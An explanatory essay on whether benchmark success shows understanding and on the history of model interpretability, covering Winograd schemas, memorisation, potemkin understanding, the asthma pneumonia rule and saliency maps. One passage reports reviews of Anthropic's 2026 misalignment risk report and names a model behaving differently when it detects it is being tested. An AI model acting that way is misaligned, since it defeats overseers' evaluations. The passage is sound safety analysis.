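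Levesque and his co-authors kept Turing's idea that behaviour can show thinking, but they wanted questions that a program couldn't dodge. They also saw that a clear right answer is not enough. Websites use captchas, images of distorted digits, to keep programs out. A program trained on an enormous database of such digits might read them as well as people do. Its behaviour would be ideal but too narrow to support a general conclusion, an objection that later applied to their own test.

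### How one word reverses the answer

The test consists of pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Almost everyone says the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

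People can work this out from what they know about containers, which the sentence doesn't state. When an object doesn't fit inside a container, either the object is too big or the container is too small. The trophy is the object and the suitcase is the container, so "too big" must describe the trophy and "too small" the suitcase.

A program without that knowledge could try a rule about word order. It would answer "suitcase" both times if it always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun, and "trophy" both times if it always chose the subject. Either way it gets one sentence right and the other wrong, and so does a program that uses any other clue the two sentences share. The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, so all such programs should average 50%, the same as guessing.

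The two sentences in a pair differ by only one word, so a program that relies on word counts has to use that word to tell them apart. It might count how often "big" and "small" each occur near "trophy" and near "suitcase" in a large collection of text. But people write about both big and small suitcases, so both words could easily occur more often near "suitcase". To get both sentences right, the program would need "big" to occur more often near "trophy" and "small" more often near "suitcase". Levesque and colleagues saw no reason to expect this, because the two words that distinguish a pair tend to appear in similar contexts. They called their schemas "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

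"The Winograd Schema Challenge" rejects pairs of sentences that a program could resolve from word associations alone. In a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, a program can find the answer by learning that pills are never pregnant. In another, a racing car passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast. The association between racing cars and speed gives the answer away, so the paper replaces the racing car with a delivery truck.

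The test also depends on an assumption about how people answer. Levesque and his co-authors argued that people must be using background knowledge, because nothing else could explain their success. They expected the same to be true of any program that succeeded.

### From guessing to 90%

Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge ever held, at a conference in 2016. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis wrote about three an hour), so the organisers began with a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns from ordinary texts. In a typical problem of this kind, from *Little Women*, the program must decide who "she" is when Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The best program got 58% right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the others relied on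 knowledge hand-written by their designers. It covered only the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones. The early failures were therefore not limited to statistical learners.

Language models then improved quickly. One way to test a model is to replace the pronoun with each noun and check which version the model rates as more probable. On a standard set of 273 schema sentences, this approach scored 63.7% in 2018. In November 2019, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reached 90.1% in *WinoGrande* with RoBERTa, a network they had trained further on similar problems. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 88.3% in 2020 without that extra training. People scored 92% in one study and 96.5% in another.

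Kocijan wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with colleagues including Marcus and two of the test's designers, Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The designers had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark, and an adequate measure of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues judge that it met the first two aims but not the third. They also admit that it was a mistake to assume a program must solve a problem the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

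### Common sense or leaked clues?

High scores alone don't support this verdict, since models that had acquired some common sense would also score well. They could have acquired it from text, where people write about sofas that are too big to fit in vans and keys that are too big for locks. A model that generalizes from these sentences can learn that when one thing doesn't fit in another, the first is the one that is too big. Levesque and his co-authors had considered associations between individual words, which don't reveal this pattern.

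Whether a pattern of this kind is a trick depends on what else a model can do with it. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about containers help people understand a sentence, plan how to load a container, and write a program for a robot that loads one. A model that could use those facts only to interpret pronouns would have little common sense. On this criterion, being able to use them in other tasks is evidence of understanding.

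Simple associations between words explain little of the success. In 2018 researchers found that they could solve 37 of the 273 sentences this way. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so the association is enough to pick the roof. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. To reach 90%, it would also have to get about 89% of the other 236 right.

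With WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove subtler clues. They paid people online to write tens of thousands of similar problems and used RoBERTa to turn each into a list of numbers. In each round of filtering, they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 random problems, to predict the answers to the rest from these numbers. They then discarded up to 500 of the problems for which at least three quarters of the predictions were right, and repeated this until fewer than 500 qualified. One discarded problem concerned a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved.

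On the filtered problems, people scored 94.0% and the best network 79.1%. Networks given only the words next to the blank scored about 50%, so the task required the rest of the sentence.

The study's best evidence for common sense comes from another test, COPA, in which a program chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Training on WinoGrande before training on COPA raised RoBERTa's score from 86.4% to 90.6%, a gain of 21 questions out of 500. A trick that works only for pronouns would not have helped on COPA. But Sakaguchi and colleagues cautioned that the gains might also mean that many tests contain similar unintended clues.

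Another of their results supports the less flattering reading. RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 unfiltered problems, but did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered ones. To learn the task, it apparently needed the patterns that the filter removes. These patterns may have given it easier examples to start learning from, or traces of them may have survived in the test problems.

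By 2021 another model had reached about 91% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues attribute this partly to flawed problems. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square", and the solver must choose which. The description of the tablecloths as square gives away the answer. Kocijan and colleagues also found that more than half of the problems left after filtering no longer had their paired sentence, which had protected against clues shared by both sentences.

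Models may also have memorised the test. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote problems to put the blank at the end of the sentence without changing the meaning. The table shows the percentage that Llama 2 70B, one of the models they tested, got right.

| Problems | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 78 | 70 |
| 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are secret | 79 | 70 |
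| 100 from the original Winograd schemas | 88 | 66 |

The rewriting also changed how the researchers calculated a model's choice, and they think this may explain part of the drop. But the change applied to all three sets, and the drop was much larger for the original schemas, 58% of which appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Memorised wording therefore probably raised the scores on Levesque's test. It doesn't explain all of the success, since the model still did better than guessing on the new wording.

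Both readings are therefore partly right. The models were less capable than their 90% scores suggested, but the accuracy that remains when the questions are reworded may well reflect some knowledge of how the world works. Kocijan and colleagues add that models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the correct explanation for the choice. A few years later, researchers studied the opposite case, models that could explain a concept but not use it.

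### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly, so one good question reveals the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example 1 if it belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere, and no smaller set would do.

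If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin legend. An exam written for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they could define. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples, and edit existing text so that it did or didn't qualify. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing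 tasks. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

In another experiment, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so less than 2% of the time. Even then, frequent self-contradiction was not common to all language models.

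These results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models' mistakes were unlike human ones, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. Instead, the researchers argue from selected examples that nobody who understood the concepts would fail this way. That argument is convincing for the rhymes but less convincing for the psychological biases, where models had to match experts' judgments of posts from an online forum. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with the experts about a particular post.

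### The same question sixteen times

A model that understands a simple question should be able to answer it repeatedly and in slightly different forms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each family. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions.

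Eighteen models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers to each of the four versions, sixteen in all, are correct. If a model answered a version correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six correct answers this is 15/15 = 1, and for five it is 5/15 = 1/3. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the family's score, so one wrong answer among 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

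The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score.

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, all sixteen would be correct only 70% of the time. Astra did much better than that because it answered nearly every question either correctly every time or wrongly every time.

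Among the twelve best models, most of the families with any wrong answer had mistakes in only one of the four versions. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model without the ability would tend to fail the other versions too. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which suggests that something in it is hard for models in general.

Most of these failures are weak evidence about understanding. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and someone who miscounts the mugs in a cluttered picture may still understand counting. In about 8%, the failures most like those Levesque had in mind, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose main condition was different. Winograd's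 pairs would also expose a program that did this.

People make mistakes too. They answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, though they were not asked sixteen times. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all four versions right only 68% of the time. Inconsistency alone therefore can't rule out understanding.

More importantly, people and models struggled with different questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The exact figure is hard to interpret because the questions had been chosen because models failed them. But the finding supports Mancoridis and colleagues' warning and adds the human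 comparison their study lacked. If machines make different mistakes from people, a good result on an exam designed around human mistakes is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

### What behaviour alone can establish

Behavioural tests can rule out particular tricks. A program that solves both sentences of many Winograd pairs can't be choosing the nearest noun, and one that does equally well after rewording isn't reciting memorised sentences. But no finite list of questions excludes every trick, and testers have to think of a trick before they can design a comparison that would expose it. The designers of the Winograd schemas thought of word order and word associations, but they underestimated what a program could learn from very large amounts of text.

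Failures can be more informative. If a score drops after a change that shouldn't matter, the behaviour must have depended partly on whatever changed. Researchers discover shortcuts this way, and can partly answer Levesque's question about what behaviour depends on, without examining the program's internals. This inference works only when the change affects one thing at a time, so the new scoring method in *WinoWhat* makes its results harder to interpret.

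A program's behaviour can also show how reliable it is on a certain kind of task, if the test questions are typical of that task. A company that wants software to read invoices can measure how often the software makes mistakes, whether or not it understands what an invoice is.

If a program passed every variation anyone could devise, Turing would have seen little point in asking whether it really thinks. Levesque could agree that this was no longer a mere semblance of intelligent behaviour, but he would still want to know how the program achieved it. Many different internal processes could produce the same answers, so finding out which one did requires looking inside the program.

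## How did missing explanations become a problem in their own right?

Engineers wanted to look inside their models long before 2011, usually because they had to decide whether a model was safe to use. This concern differs from Chomsky's. A driver or a doctor can rely on a model without learning anything from it about roads or lungs, but somebody may get hurt if the model goes wrong for reasons nobody can see.

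### A vehicle that steered by the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a van-like military vehicle. The network received pictures from a camera and learned to imitate his steering. Pomerleau would drive for a few minutes and then let the network take over. All seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash. He told the story in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016).

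Pomerleau then had to find out why. Training had spread what the network had learned over many connection strengths, which are very hard to decipher, so he showed the network many different images and observed how it responded. It had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, which is why it failed at the bridge.

The grass was a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues later described. Pomerleau asked which part of the picture the network was using, a narrow question that he could answer without a theory of driving. Braun might have said more broadly that the network failed because it didn't understand roads. Pomerleau found his answer by testing the network's behaviour, which shows that people can sometimes explain a model's failure without being able to read its parameters. But he only knew to look for a cause after the vehicle had swerved.

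A more famous story, about tanks, has much weaker support. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network works on the test photographs but fails in the field because it has learned to recognise the weather, which differed between the pictures with tanks and those without. The retellings disagree about the details, and nobody has traced them to a published experiment, though Pomerleau's network shows that such a mistake is possible.

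### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), neural networks made the best predictions. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum method that Breiman also tested.

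The project also tried a less accurate program that wrote its predictions as rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care, and their risk would have been much higher.

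Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed the danger, because doctors had treated those patients the same way. The model would have been accurate until a hospital used it, which would have changed the treatment that made it accurate.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as leaving out the asthma patients or the information about asthma. But they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might advise against admitting them too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

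Nobody showed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they "certainly" had, since the rule program had found it in the data. In slides from 2017, Caruana wrote only that the network "probably did, too". The researchers could have checked by giving a network the same patient record with and without asthma and comparing the predicted risks. But they would have had to suspect asthma first, and in this project the suspicion came from reading the rules.

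### What the graphs revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each of them by 46 features, such as age, temperature and the results of blood tests. The model adds up a risk score:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for one feature. The last sum allows for pairs of features whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The program chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs. A final step turns the score into a probability of death:

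p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to 23% or more.

A doctor can look through the graphs one at a time. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as in the 1990s, and an expert could delete or redraw it without retraining the model. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was also because these patients received earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old neural network had learned about chest pain too, but nobody knew because the rule program had no rule about it. Reading one model can therefore miss what another has learned from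 the same data.

The readable model was also the most accurate of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, but they show that the trade-off Breiman described between accuracy and interpretability doesn't always hold.

One graph of risk against heart rate mainly showed the researchers how the hospital recorded its data. Risk rose for very low and very high heart rates but hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records contained a zero for 91% of patients, whose heart rate was either unmeasured or assumed to be normal.

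The asthma case also shows how the two kinds of explanation depend on each other. The graph explains the model by showing how much asthma lowers the predicted risk. It doesn't explain why asthma patients survived, and a reader who knew nothing about hospitals might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Only someone who also knows about intensive care, which was not among the 46 features, would see the danger. Caruana and colleagues say that such models are not causal and leave human experts to work out the causes.

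### Why passing tests may not be enough

In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, set out a general argument for being able to inspect a system, which he presented in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* as a common view among engineers. Tests can give some confidence that a system will behave as intended, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. People who also understand how the system works have more ways to check it. Many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent, so Muehlhauser suggested investing more in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones easier to understand.

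A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of possible cases. If each of the 46 features in the pneumonia data were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^46 possible patients, or about 70 trillion. Caruana and colleagues had 4,352 patients in their test set. Random testing can still put an upper bound on the average failure rate. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure. This bound applies only to cases from the same source as the tests, so it would not have covered Pomerleau's bridge.

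MIRI also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, who wrote that with a complicated neural network it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it made a judgment, while an auditor could inspect a decision tree. In their example, a bank uses a program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race. Statistics nevertheless show that approvals of black applicants have been falling. Testing has already revealed a problem in this case, and inspection might show its cause, perhaps that the program uses addresses in a way that disadvantages people from poor areas.

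Being able to inspect a system does not guarantee that it is safe. MIRI discusses formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Intel had reason to value such proofs after a faulty processor cost it $500 million. But John Fox, who worked on AI in medicine, warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee what could go wrong. Reading a model has the same limitation, since the asthma graph helps only if the reader recognises that what it shows is dangerous.

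Muehlhauser himself doubted parts of the common view that systems that reason with hand-written logical rules are more transparent than those that learn from data. He granted that 200 rules might be easier to understand than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but asked whether 100,000 rules would still be easier to understand than 100,000 probabilities. Users can at least query the probabilistic system for the probability of a given statement. He also wondered whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, and how much transparency depends on the software people use to inspect a system.

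The doubt about size also applies to readable learned models. Caruana and colleagues also trained their additive model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, using 3,956 features. That model had more than 4,000 graphs, and they showed only the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. They expected that fewer than 100 graphs would usually matter for any one patient, so a doctor could still check a single prediction. Checking the whole model for something like the asthma pattern would take much more work.

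This is a problem for people who hoped symbols would make AI understandable. Marcus pointed out that neural networks lack readable names. Such names make each part of a program easier to follow, but people may still be unable to predict what 100,000 named parts will do together.

### The same argument in 2026

Thirteen years later, evaluators faced a similar problem with much more capable systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. The report called it "very unlikely" that the models were severely misaligned in all situations without the company noticing. Anthropic supported this claim partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with tests of how the current ones behave.

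Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

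A model that can recognise a test makes the 2013 argument stronger. METR (2026), in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were, because a model's awareness of being tested might weaken them. Anthropic listed this awareness among the limitations of its report. Pomerleau could in principle have added bridges to his tests, but if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, adding more tests that it can detect won't show how it behaves in real use.

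Unlike Muehlhauser's summary, the October review adds that people need less assurance about a system that can't do much damage, whether or not they understand it. But this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable.

Some of the uncertainty came from outside evaluators' limited access to information. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. Nonpublic examples made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Better access can solve this part of the problem without any progress in explaining models.

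### Funding and defining a field

The success of neural networks made the old worry more urgent. Scientific American reports that several groups began to study the black-box problem in 2012, the year of the Toronto network's success. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned a programme on explainable artificial intelligence in 2015 and began four years of research in 2017. The programme made the abbreviation XAI popular.

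DARPA wanted people to understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on something a program has flagged in a mass of data, and operators, who have to decide when to send out an autonomous vehicle and what to let it do. Eleven teams developed learning methods that came with explanations, while another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA judged the explanations by whether they helped the people who would rely on the programs.

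By 2016, many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) collected the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretability, which included trust, finding causes, informing human decisions and checking for fairness. Lipton thought that in each case, people wanted an interpretation because a model's score on test data didn't measure something they cared about.

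Transferability is another aim on Lipton's list. He observes that people are much better than programs at applying what they have learned in unfamiliar situations. Unlike Braun, who was concerned with what the program understands, Lipton focuses on people's understanding of the program, which might let them predict where it will fail. His example is the pneumonia model, whose use would have changed the conditions under which it had learned.

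Lipton's other example shows that a readable model can still fail in this way. FICO, a company that produces credit scores, used logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, which lowers the share of available credit they use but doesn't make them better able to repay a loan. FICO itself published advice on raising scores. Understanding the model lets its owner anticipate this weakness, but also helps borrowers exploit it.

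Lipton also questioned the common claim that simple weighted sums are interpretable and neural networks aren't. He distinguished several things that "transparent" might mean:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each input and parameter has a meaning that people can grasp.
- People understand the training method well enough to know, for instance, that it will always reach the same solution.

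A weighted sum with thousands of inputs fails the first test, and its weights can mislead people on the second. The weight for flu vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also identify patients who are old, very young or have weak immune systems. Lipton concluded, much as Muehlhauser had suspected, that a long list of rules could be less transparent than a small neural network. He also warned that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust might hinder improvements in health care if it meant giving up more accurate models.

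Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They think some systems don't need it, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes have minor consequences and engineers have studied the task thoroughly. Explanations become necessary when people can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want its loan decisions to be fair without being able to write down everything that fairness requires. They also give the example of safety, because nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail.

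Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure of a missile's position can estimate the possible error and include it in their calculations. The researchers in the pneumonia project could not do this for patterns they had not thought of.

The paper also proposes ways to test whether an explanation is good. The most direct is to have experts use it in their real work and see, for example, whether doctors make better diagnoses with it. An easier method uses ordinary people and simpler tasks. Researchers might show them an explanation and a new input, and ask them to predict the model's output. The handshake table is perfectly interpretable by that standard. The easiest method involves no people and measures some property of the model instead, such as the size of a decision tree. Using tree size is only convincing if earlier experiments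 have shown that people understand smaller trees better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes their paper and Lipton's as responses to a lack of agreement and rigour about what interpretability is and how to study it.

### A right to an explanation

Both papers also mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would create a "right to explanation". Lipton asked what form such an explanation should take, and how anyone could show that it was correct and not just soothing. Since the law also lets people contest decisions, he thought an explanation should contain claims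 that those people could disprove.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the right to an explanation existed. The General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Its Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this required only a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that information is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

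The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

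The Court ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

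Under the ruling, the customer can learn how the agency used her data, but the agency doesn't have to explain why people with similar data fail to pay their bills. The Court also wants the explanation to be accurate about what the agency actually did, yet short and simple enough for an ordinary customer, and these requirements can conflict. An agency with a readable scoring model can meet both. If it used a large neural network, it could still change one item of data, run the program again and report the new result. That report would be true and easy to understand, and the agency could give it without knowing how the network works.

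### Did the early critics have any influence?

Engineers knew about the problem before the critics of 2011 to 2013 raised it, so the critics could at most have drawn attention to it. Pomerleau was trying to open the black box in 1991, and opacity kept neural networks out of a clinical trial a few years later. MIRI quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that people could keep control of them.

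The citations give no sign that the earlier dispute over statistical learning influenced these papers. Neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim cite Braun, Chomsky, Norvig, Levesque or Marcus. MIRI cites Norvig's textbook, but for its chapters on logic and planning. The missing citations are only moderately strong evidence against influence, because people often know arguments they don't cite, especially from blogs and interviews, and Norvig's exchange with Chomsky was widely read. Still, a claim of influence needs some positive support, and the motives given in these papers concern medicine, criminal justice, discrimination, safety and European law, with no mention of the dispute.

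Other lines of influence are easier to document. Lipton cites the pneumonia study in his opening sentence and uses it again to explain transferability. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky on discrimination, not safety. Marcus's 2018 citations suggest that interpretability research influenced him rather than the reverse.

The name XAI obscures this history. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that recent work has mistakenly treated the older field of interpretable machine learning as part of XAI, and that reviews fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that people can read. Caruana and colleagues belong to the second tradition, which goes back at least to the rule programs of the 1990s. Someone who thinks the subject began with DARPA will miss those programs and may look for its origins in the better-known arguments of 2011.

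The critics and the interpretability researchers were both responding to the success of methods that predict well but are hard to understand, so they sometimes sound alike. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, told Scientific American that a scientist isn't satisfied with telling cats from dogs and wants to be able to state the difference. Chomsky could have said this about language. But his remedy was to stop approximating data and look for principles, while many of the researchers in the article wanted to study the trained networks. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagined a network that predicts breast cancer from signs in healthy-looking tissue that no doctor knows about. Explaining that network would also tell doctors something new about the disease, although they would still have to find out why those signs precede cancer.

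## Do methods for explaining a model show why it gave its answer?

Doctors could learn from the network Vedaldi imagined only if they knew which parts of a scan it was responding to. In 2013, he and two other researchers had published a way of mapping each pixel's influence. Most such methods produce post hoc explanations, which account for a model's output using a separate procedure after training. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, not just a believable cause. People usually can't check this directly without already knowing how the network works, so researchers have invented indirect tests.

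### How much would a small change matter?

One way to explain a prediction is to calculate how it would change if the input were slightly different. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, applied this idea to classifiers that give a probability p. Their explanation for a particular input x₀ is the gradient

η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀)

which is a list of slopes, one for each feature. A positive slope means that a slight increase in the feature would raise the probability, and a steep slope means that it would do so sharply.

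Take an invented model with two features:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(3x₁ + x₂)))

Its slopes are 3p(1 − p) for x₁ and p(1 − p) for x₂. When both features are 0, p is 0.5 and the explanation is (0.75, 0.25), so a small change in x₁ changes p three times as much as the same change in x₂. When both are 2, p is 0.9997 and the explanation shrinks to about (0.001, 0.0003). Small changes hardly affect p when it is this close to 1, and the slopes do little to explain why it is so high. Baehrens and colleagues discuss the extreme case of an input at the exact point where the probability peaks, where every slope is zero.

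In this model x₁ always matters three times as much as x₂, but in more complicated models the relative importance of the inputs varies from one case to another. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise points inside a right-angled triangle. Near each of the two shorter sides, its output depended almost entirely on one coordinate, and near the longest side it depended on both. A single ranking for the whole dataset would show the coordinates as equally important, hiding these differences.

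The researchers also tried the method on a problem where chemists knew part of the answer. They trained a model to use counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, then explained its predictions for 4,512 new compounds. Chemists knew that ten of the substructures tend to cause mutations and that five counteract this. When the researchers ranked all 142 by average slope, nine of the harmful ones had an average rank of 19 and the five protective ones an average rank of 138. The tenth harmful one occurred in very few compounds.

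The slopes also showed that epoxides, a group that usually makes compounds mutagenic, did not push the model's predictions for steroids towards mutagenic. Chemists had reported this exception in 1983. Another harmful group also seemed to matter less in steroids, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of that. Vedaldi hoped for discoveries of this kind. But the slopes describe only the model, and chemists would have to test in a laboratory whether steroids really behave this way.

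Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same idea for image networks. Near a given photograph I₀, they approximated the network's score S for a class such as "dog" by a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each weight in w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel. In a saliency map, each pixel's brightness shows the size of its slope, whether positive or negative. Backpropagation can find all these slopes in a single pass.

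The bright areas tended to lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, although their training data did not include the objects' locations. This result doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because a map that outlined whatever object was in the picture would do well in the contest even if the network was using the background to choose its answer.

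### Scrambling the network

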